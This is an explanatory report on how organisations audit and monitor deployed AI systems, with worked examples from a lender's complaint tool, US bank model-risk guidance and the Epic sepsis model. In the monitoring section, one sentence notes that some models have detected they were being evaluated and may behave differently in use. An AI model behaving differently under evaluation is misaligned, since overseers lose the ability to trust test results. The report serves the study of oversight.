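# How organisations verify that deployed AI systems meet governance requirements and detect problems after release

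## Requirements, roles and evidence

Governance requirements are duties, set by a law, standard, contract or company policy, about how an organisation's AI systems behave. For example, a law may forbid a hiring tool from disadvantaging one sex, and a company's policy may require a person to approve every loan refusal. Several parties check that a system in use meets its requirements: the staff who run it, their colleagues in risk and compliance, internal auditors, outside audit firms and regulators. Some of this work is planned testing against known requirements, and the rest is searching for behaviour that nobody predicted before release.

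An organisation's duties depend on its place in the supply chain. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A bank that builds an AI tool for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, contains both terms. The 2026 amendments, which are marked in the text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, did not change either definition.

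### One complaint tool, from requirement to remedy

A hypothetical lender receives 3,000 complaints a month about its loans. It buys an AI tool from a software company to sort each complaint into an urgent or an ordinary queue. The software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

The lender's own policy requires a trained adviser to see a complaint within two working days if the borrower reports being unable to pay. Complaints in the ordinary queue can wait three weeks, so a hardship complaint sent there by mistake could miss the deadline. The lender sets up a control, which is a step meant to ensure that it meets the requirement. Before release in January, and once a quarter afterwards, staff run the tool on 500 old complaints that they have already labelled by hand. The tool must send at least 95% of the hardship cases to the urgent queue, and the head of complaints signs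 the result. The evidence consists of the test results, the signatures, and logs of where the tool sent each complaint and when.

In September an internal auditor reviews the tool. She can ask three separate questions.

Does the required process exist? It does. The lender has a written policy, a test procedure and a named person who signs.

Staff followed it. They ran the test in January, March and June. The tool scored 97% each time, and the head of complaints signed every result.

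To judge whether the system behaves acceptably, the auditor needs live complaints. She draws 4,000 at random from the 18,000 that arrived between March and August and asks experienced advisers to read them without seeing the tool's choice. They find 400 hardship cases, of which the tool had sent 381 (95.25%) to the urgent queue, still above the lender's threshold. When she splits the results by language, she finds that the tool caught 353 of the 360 English cases (98%) but only 28 of the 40 Spanish ones (70%). The test file contained only English complaints, but on 2 March the lender had taken over a set of loans from another firm, many of whose customers write in Spanish.

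The lender had a proper process and followed it exactly, but about three in ten borrowers who reported hardship in Spanish still ended up in the slow queue.

Some auditors refuse to grade on averages because they so often hide this sort of failure. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes the method of the audit firm Eticas. The firm uses bands fixed in advance to convert each test's measured value into a severity from 0 to 5, and the worst severity sets a grade from A to E. The paper's worked example, on leaks of personal data, also calculates the rate for each type of data separately, because a pooled rate would understate the type that leaks most. The method's weakness is that the bands depend on a judgement about where tolerable ends and serious begins. The firm describes the bands it has published as a first calibration and keeps most of the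 others private, so an outsider cannot recalculate most of its grades.

In the finding, the auditor compares the evidence with the requirement. In the sample, 12 hardship complaints in Spanish missed the urgent queue, which suggests about 54 over the six months, and the lender's own test could not have revealed them. The remedy must help the people already affected as well as fix the tool. Staff reread every Spanish complaint received since 2 March and send new ones straight to a person. They also add Spanish complaints to the test file and report results by language from then on. Three months later, the auditor draws a fresh sample to check whether these changes worked.

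What an auditor can verify depends on the information she can see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts this information into four types: structural (such as policies and organisation charts), procedural (such as control designs), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs and code). Policies and control designs can show that a process exists, but not what happened in a particular case.

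### Who checks, and who may stop the system

Many organisations divide this work according to the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body. The model dates from 2013, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* dates the current version to 8 July 2026. The first line runs the system and owns its risks. The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, tests whether the controls work and reports to the board. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the 2026 revision kept this core division of roles.

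The model leaves job titles to each organisation. At the lender, a sensible arrangement would look like this:

| Role | Place in the model | Work | Power to stop the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner (the head of complaints) | First line | Runs the tool, signs the tests, answers for the results | Yes, at any time |
| Incident lead | First line | Takes charge when a warning looks serious | Yes, during an incident |
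| Risk or compliance officer | Second line | Reviews the test procedure and results, challenges the owner | Only if the board has granted it |
| Internal auditor | Third line | Tests whether the controls work | No; recommends, and reports to the board committee |
| Board committee | Above the lines | Oversees risk, receives the reports | Can order management to stop it |

The lender's internal auditor should not be able to pause the system, although she knows most about the fault. Pausing it is a management decision, and if she made it, she would have to judge her own work next year. Under the IIA's 2020 Three Lines Model, internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of such decisions and giving no assurance on anything they recently ran. She needs a quick way to reach someone who can pause the system, and the lender should name that person and a weekend deputy in writing before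 release.

Reporting lines matter for a similar reason. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that at an AI company the first line report to the chief executive, the second to the board or its risk committee, and the third to the board or its audit committee. If the lender's auditor instead worked for the head of complaints, she would have to criticise the person who sets her pay. That person could keep her finding out of the audit without anyone lying, by suggesting that she check only the signed test records, which are in order. To prevent this, the IIA has the board hire and fire the chief auditor, approve the audit plan and budget, and meet the chief auditor without managers present.

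The second line has no such protection. The same paper concedes that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever the reporting lines. The second line's boundary is also vague. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the risk specialist Norman Marks complains that the 2026 wording would include information security, finance and even production supervisors. He also doubts that the model changes any decision a board makes. His complaint about the boundary is fair for whole departments, but it matters less for a single AI system, because the lender can assign each duty to a named person without deciding which line the whole finance department belongs to.

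Independence can also go too far, because auditors who never talk to the call centre will not hear what borrowers are saying. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 60% of organisations had not started coordinating their checks or were in the early stages. Only 9% of respondents reported a mature effort.

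### Kinds of audit and strengths of conclusion

Internal auditors can usually see the most, because they work at the company, know its systems and can return to check them again. Outsiders have less reason to believe their findings, partly because companies seldom publish them (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

A commissioned external audit gains credibility from using a firm with no stake in the tool. But the client still chooses the firm, pays it and agrees the scope, and the contract fixes what the auditors may see. If the provider's contract keeps the model closed, the lender cannot show it to any firm it hires. Verma and colleagues add that an external audit after release may find harm that has been spreading for months.

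A regulatory audit is the type of audit most independent of the company, because a public authority decides what to examine and has limited legal power to demand records. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities have this role, and the AI Act also places monitoring duties on providers. However, a regulator oversees many companies, knows each one less well than its own staff do, and often starts from documents the company wrote.

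The strength of an audit's conclusion depends on the work behind it, whoever does the audit. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard that accountants use for audits of matters other than past financial results, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then state a positive opinion that the tool met the requirement. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept a higher risk, and report only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material error.

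At the lender, a limited engagement might consist of interviewing the head of complaints and checking the three signed tests. The auditors would have found nothing wrong and could truthfully have said so. Reasonable assurance would have required something like the rereading of the 4,000 complaints, and even that would leave some risk of a wrong conclusion. The standard also distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. A hundred more runs on the same English test file would have given the lender much more evidence without improving its quality.

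### After release: the monitoring loop

A better test in January could have helped the lender avoid only part of this. The lender could have included Spanish, but it had no way of knowing that it would buy those loans. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives more general reasons why tests before release can miss problems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with over 250 participants. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so one good answer does not guarantee the next. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

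Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in their relation to outcomes, and it can make earlier test results misleading. The lender's borrowers changed between January and September, while its tool stayed the same.

Post-deployment monitoring, the continuing collection and review of evidence on how a released system behaves, exists to catch such things. It works as a loop:

1. Signal. Something suggests trouble, such as an angry phone call or a sudden dip in the urgent queue.
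2. Triage. Someone judges whether it is noise or a pattern, and how bad it could get. A near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not, deserves the same attention as actual harm.
3. Escalation. The warning goes to a person with the authority to pause or withdraw the system.
4. Containment. That person limits the damage, often before anyone knows the cause. Sending every Spanish complaint to a human would do.
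5. Correction. The lender or the provider repairs the cause and tests the repair.
6. Report. The lender informs its board, the provider, the affected borrowers and, where the law requires it, a regulator. New cases go into the test file.

The loop can fail at any step, and at the lender it failed at triage. On 20 April a woman rang to ask why nobody had answered her father's letter in Spanish about missed payments. The call handler apologised, found the letter, passed it to an adviser and closed the case. He had no instruction to ask whether the tool had misfiled other letters, and nobody who ran the tool read call notes. Practitioners described the same gap to Rao and colleagues. They asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" and were unsure what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

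Detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and the moment the responsible organisation recognises it. The lender's delay was 28 weeks, from 2 March, when the problem began, to 14 September, when the head of complaints accepted the auditor's finding. The phone call came after seven weeks, and for the remaining 21 the evidence was already in the lender's own records. A rule about call notes could have shortened the delay at almost no cost, whereas more testing would have been an expensive way to do so.

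Both the start and the end of that measurement are open to dispute. Companies can usually establish the start only afterwards, from logs, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may never establish it. The end depends on whose knowledge counts. If the call handler's knowledge counts, the lender knew in April. A company has an obvious interest in a later date when a legal deadline runs from the day it became aware.

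Some delay in detecting errors is unavoidable, because the right answer is often known only later, if at all. If the system sends a letter reporting hardship to the ordinary queue, nobody learns of the mistake until a person reads the letter. The provider and deployer also each hold only part of the evidence. The lender can see what happened to its own borrowers but can't compare its results with other lenders'. The provider may have fifty lenders as customers, several with the same fault, and will not find out unless they report it.

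## Banks: independent validation of models in use

Banks used statistical models to decide on loans long before they adopted chatbots, and US supervisors have advised them on checking those models since at least 1997. That advice centres on independent validation, which means testing by competent people who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval.

### The guidance in force in late 2026

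The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. In their view, trouble arises mainly when a model is wrong or when staff use a sound model for something it does not suit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third federal supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017, though generally not for banks with less than $1 billion in assets (ABA Banking Journal, 2017).

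On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All that the Federal Reserve and OCC supervise, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
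| Force | Supervisors expected every bank's policies to be consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Harm in view | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | Generally assesses it, if the bank gives audit a part in this work |
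| Generative and agentic AI | No separate treatment | Outside the scope |

The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. But if a faulty model refuses a good applicant, the narrower description of harm, read literally, hardly covers it, because the applicant is worse off while the bank may lose almost nothing. The applicant has to rely on other law for protection, such as the ban on discrimination in lending.

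In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning remains covered, so the guidance applies to a machine-learned credit score but not to a chatbot built on a language model. Each bank must choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through its ordinary risk management. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the fair point that a technology can change too fast for a fixed framework and still need governance.

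On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title uses the US government's new term for AI, which follows an executive order from that autumn. The framework mostly concerns generative and agentic systems. It assesses risk by the consequences of failure, how much power the system is given and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework creates no expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask.

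### One credit model, from inventory to audit

A hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets builds a machine-learning model that predicts whether an applicant for a car loan will default within a year. The bank follows the process described in the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the attachment to SR 11-7. SR 26-2 keeps the main stages of this older process but leaves more of the detail to the bank.

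A bank starts by entering the model in its inventory, because every later check will miss a model that isn't listed there. The inventory is a central list of models in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validations.

The bank then decides how much checking the model needs, a step banks call risk tiering. Under SR 26-2, this is based largely on materiality, meaning how much business depends on the model's output and what the output is used for. The car-loan model affects $4 billion of lending a year, so the bank puts it in the top tier. A model that forecasts queues in branches goes in the bottom tier, where the bank does little more than list it and monitor whether its use grows.

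The developers hand over a file describing the model's purpose, data, assumptions, test results and known weaknesses. A competent reader who has not worked on the model should be able to understand from the file how the model works and where it is likely to fail.

A validator now looks for faults. She checks whether the training data resemble the bank's customers, changes inputs slightly to see whether the scores jump, tries extreme values and compares the predictions with those of a simpler model. She finds that self-employed people make up 11% of applicants but only 2% of the training data, and that the model predicts their defaults poorly.

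When validators find significant deficiencies, the 2011 guidance calls for the bank to withhold the model or allow it only under tight constraints. The bank approves this one on the condition that loan officers decide self-employed applications without the score until the developers have better data. It enforces the condition in the software because a busy branch could overlook a memo. SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete in urgent cases, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

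Monitoring begins on the first day of use. Staff verify that the data feeds are accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval and that the model still performs as expected. They also track overrides, where a loan officer sets the model's score aside. If officers override the model often, or regularly get better results by doing so, the model probably needs repair.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change. The yearly review could confirm that the earlier validation still held instead of repeating it in full. SR 26-2 lets banks set the review interval themselves.

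Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, checks the whole process without repeating the validation. Auditors test whether the model inventory is complete, whether validators finished their work on time and had the necessary skills, and whether the bank enforces the conditions validators set. For the car-loan model, auditors could sample 50 applications from self-employed people and confirm that a loan officer decided each one.

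### Effective challenge

Validation is useful only if it can lead to changes in the model. Supervisors call this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. In 2011 they said that it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Validators need enough technical skill to question the developers' choices. They also need to know the business the model serves. Someone validating a car-loan model, for example, may otherwise miss that dealers send the bank a different sort of customer in December. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has an incentive to approve the model quickly, so the OCC text recommends tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

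Even a skilled and impartial validator may be ignored. The 2011 guidance gave risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. At the lender with the complaint tool, the risk officer had that authority only if the board had granted it. SR 26-2 states that challengers should have enough standing and influence to bring about change, but it no longer includes the explicit power to restrict a model's use.

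The agencies also wrote in 2026 that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the bank's organisation chart. They are right, since a separate department can do useless work. But examiners have to read the validations to judge their rigour, whereas they can check a reporting line in minutes.

People who use a model also challenge it, but selectively. A sales manager will soon complain if the car-loan model refuses good customers, but is much less likely to complain if it accepts bad ones.

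### Comparing forecasts with results

Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses a period the developers did not use to build the model, and the same time horizon as the forecast.

Suppose the bank makes 10,000 car loans. The model puts 5,000 borrowers in a low-risk band with a predicted default rate of 2%, 3,000 in a medium band at 5% and 2,000 in a high band at 10%. It therefore forecasts 100 + 150 + 200 = 450 defaults. A year later, 740 borrowers have defaulted.

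If the predicted rates were right and borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the total number of defaults would fall between about 410 and 490 in 95% of cases. The true range is wider because a recession hits many borrowers at once. The bank has to work out whether the gap between predicted and actual defaults comes from a missing factor, a faulty assumption or bad luck.

The default rates in each band help the bank decide whether to recalibrate or rebuild the model. If they were 4%, 8% and 15%, the model still ranked borrowers correctly but predicted too low a rate for every band, so recalibration might be enough. If borrowers in the low-risk band defaulted more often than those in the high-risk band, the bank would probably have to rebuild the model.

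Outcomes analysis is slow because the bank has to wait a year for the first full results, and by then it has made another year's loans with the same model. The 2011 guidance therefore recommends adding early-warning measures. In this case, the bank could track missed payments in the first three months. The analysis also leaves out the people the bank refused, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

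### The population stability index

While banks wait for outcomes, they can watch whether the people they are scoring have changed. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of people in each score band with the share the bank expected:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The sum runs over all the bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. If the car-loan bank expected shares of 50%, 30% and 20% but now sees 40%, 30% and 30%, the calculation is:

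| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.063** |

By convention, a value below 0.10 means little shift, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate shift, and above 0.25 a significant shift that requires action. The example would therefore raise no alarm, although the high-risk band has grown by half. Yurdakul (2018) objected in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that banks use these levels without reference to how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

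The index can rise sharply by chance when the sample is small. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, derived a standard error for the index and applied it to a public set of loan applications. Their weekly index for the number of credit inquiries spiked in April 2020, when lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week. The spike was mostly noise, but a smaller, lasting rise from May onwards was real drift.

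By their formula, a PSI of 0.063 calculated from 10,000 new applications and a reference group of 10,000 has a 95% interval of about 0.056 to 0.070. With only 100 new applications, the interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.110, so the bank can't tell whether the PSI has crossed the first warning line. With ten bands and 82 applications, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.11.

A model can have a low PSI and still make wrong decisions. In the back-test above, the borrowers fell into the bands as expected, 50/30/20, so the index was zero while the model missed 290 defaults. The relation between borrowers' characteristics and their defaults had changed, which the index could not detect because its formula does not include defaults. A model that was wrong from its first day can also have a stable index. The index can also rise when the model is right. In the 40/30/30 example, riskier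 people may have applied and the model may have scored all of them correctly.

### Machine learning and language models in 2025 and 2026

These methods work fairly well for machine-learned credit scores, because the bank can still compare a score with whether the borrower later defaulted. A chatbot's answer about a mortgage has no such outcome to check it against, so the methods work badly for language models. The bank instead needs people to read samples of real conversations, much as the auditor's advisers reread complaints.

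Supervisors' reports suggest that banks are still working out how to validate AI models. The OCC's December 2025 risk report found that banks of all sizes were exploring AI and some were using sophisticated models in underwriting and fraud detection, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). By spring 2026, the OCC expected that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to material financial decisions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's warning about "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving".

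*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that routine examinations now include questions about AI governance, vendors and kill switches, which are ways to shut a system down quickly. The regulators were not yet prescriptive and mainly wanted to understand how banks used the technology, according to sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received examination questions, document lists and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September. These reports are better evidence of what supervisors want to know than of how well banks validate language models.

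### When validation turns into paperwork

A bank can have a complete inventory, extensive documentation and on-time reviews for a model that nobody has seriously tried to make fail. Some evidence suggests that the older guidance encouraged this. In 2025 the OCC clarified that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* presents the clarification as a correction of earlier misreadings. Small banks that thought annual validation was required had a reason to produce a report every year, whether or not anything had changed.

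The files are still useful, because without a record of the self-employed condition, an auditor could not test whether the bank enforced it, and a new validator would have to rediscover the weakness. But validation should be judged by its results, and the 2011 guidance already contained a good test, which is whether the bank has changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. If a bank's validators have passed 60 models in a row without conditions, the models may be excellent, but the board should ask to see which tests the validators ran.

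The agencies responded in 2026 by relaxing their expectations. That should spare banks some pointless reports, but it also makes it easier for a bank that dislikes having its models challenged to cut that scrutiny along with the paperwork. Politicians disagree about how strict examiners should be. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing AI risks, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

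### A vendor's model that changes without notice

When a bank buys a model, the vendor may keep the code and training data secret. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank was still responsible for validating its own use of the product. It was expected to ask the vendor for test results and known limitations, vary the inputs to see how the outputs changed, compare the model with alternatives and check its forecasts against the bank's own results. The bank was also expected to have a plan in case the product became unavailable. SR 26-2 keeps the principle that banks should validate and monitor the models they buy.

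All of this works best if the model stays the same between checks. The vendor of a language model may update it overnight, leaving the bank with a version that nobody there has validated. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's 2026 framework allows banks to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to how quickly a model changes and how much they rely on continuously updated products. The framework largely leaves banks to decide how to do this.

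The best place to start is the contract with the vendor, in which a bank can ask for a fixed model version, notice of every change, and enough time to test a new version before the vendor withdraws the old one. A large bank may get these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

The bank can also check for changes itself by sending the model the same test questions every night. Suppose it sends 400 questions, and staff find that about 1% of the answers normally differ in substance from the night before. If 8% differ one morning, something has probably changed, and the bank can send the work to people while validators investigate. The test will miss any change that its questions do not cover, just as the lender's English test file missed the Spanish complaints. If the vendor will not promise notice of changes, it would be safer for the bank to use the model only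 for tasks where an employee checks each output before anyone relies on it.

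## Hospitals: checking a bought sepsis model on local patients

Hospitals also buy many of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of US hospitals using predictive models in 2024 had some from the company that supplies their electronic patient records. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious.

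Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of patient records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the software calculates a risk score for each patient. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets, staff receive an alert. Epic is the provider and each hospital is a deployer.

### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 6.6%.

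Researchers usually summarise how well a score separates two groups by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a random patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the value at Michigan was 0.63.

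MedCity News (2021) took this to mean that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a common misreading. The AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds. At the threshold the researchers used, a score of 6, the model was right about 80% of stays, but a model that never gave an alert would have been right about 93%, because most patients do not get sepsis. The full counts, worked out from the study's figures, are more informative:

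| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert: 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis that triggered none: 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. A nurse who has just received an alert needs a third figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who do develop sepsis. It depends on the other two figures and on how common sepsis is:

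PPV = (sensitivity × sepsis rate) / [sensitivity × sepsis rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − sepsis rate)]

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. If a nurse takes ten minutes to assess each flagged patient, she spends 70 minutes on patients without sepsis for every patient who has it. The absence of an alert isn't very reassuring either, since two-thirds of the sepsis cases triggered none. In a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV below 4%, or about 26 flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

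Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already acted. In 183 of the 843 cases the model caught, the patient had not received antibiotics promptly. The hospital would have had to follow up about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient. That might still be worth the effort for a condition this deadly, but only if staff keep responding when most alerts don't lead to such a patient.

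Epic disputed the findings, telling the Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently (*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*). The objection about the definition has some merit. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered a definition based on billing codes alone too imprecise to be useful to patients. The calibration objection is weaker, because a different threshold would have exchanged missed cases for false alarms but could not have raised the AUROC, which covers every threshold. If the model needed fitting to local patients, hospitals needed to know that before they used it.

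The Michigan paper appeared three years after the model's release, although every hospital that used the model had the records needed to make the same comparison. This version also performed poorly in later tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined two county emergency departments in Texas, where the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and the median warning came zero minutes before the sepsis began.

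### The second version

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared. The new version, released in 2022, replaced the old formula with a large set of decision trees and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before clinical use, according to company documents obtained by STAT. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* calls this a major shift.

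The largest outside test of version 2 came in February 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each trained the model locally. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

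| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold needed | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 0.92 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. Yet Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

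The thresholds in the table are the best argument for local testing, because neither hospital could have learned from the other's results how a copied threshold would perform on its own patients. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory many more false alarms.

A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). They first judged each stay by a single score, using the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false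 alerts for every true one. But this method ignores any false alerts that a patient triggered days before sepsis began, and most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for false alerts.

The team then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When Wong and colleagues judged individual predictions over 12 hours, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.85. The methods differ, and local training may explain part of the gap. Still, the hour-by-hour figure is closer to what nurses experience, and a hospital that sees only the per-stay figure will probably underestimate their workload.

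Many hospitals silence further alerts on a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. In the Boston data, however, the same silence lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, because an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one. A hospital should therefore test the silencing rule together with the model, since it uses both on patients.

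### Why one hospital's result does not transfer

A sepsis model's accuracy depends partly on the hospital's patients. Sepsis that begins before admission is easier to predict than sepsis that develops in a patient who is already seriously ill. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, a referral centre for complicated illness. An earlier study of nine hospitals found that version 1 of Epic's model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

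Hospitals also vary in how quickly they take a blood count, and version 2 can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to leave them out of the results in the table. Staff there could not have relied on the model for those patients.

Hospitals may also disagree about who had sepsis. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* points out that discharge codes contain errors and that institutions assign them differently. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore record different sepsis rates and measure different accuracy for the same model. A hospital should settle its definition of sepsis before the test and ask doctors to read a sample of records, including some without alerts.

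A hospital's average results can also hide poor performance for some of its patients. In Boston, the model, using a single threshold, caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. The second figure is rough because only 54 of the younger patients' stays involved sepsis, but it would matter to a hospital with many young patients. Wong and colleagues, however, found no marked differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from the groups' different sepsis rates.

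### When a warning changes the outcome

A sepsis alert is meant to prompt staff to treat the patient, and the treatment can prevent the event that the hospital later uses to judge the alert. This problem is less common with a bank's default forecast, which does not usually cause the borrower to repay.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Nurses act on the alerts and prevent 20 of those cases. The records show only the remaining ten, so the PPV appears to have fallen from 30% to 10%. A monitoring team that looked only at this figure might switch off the model, even though its alerts had helped prevent 20 cases.

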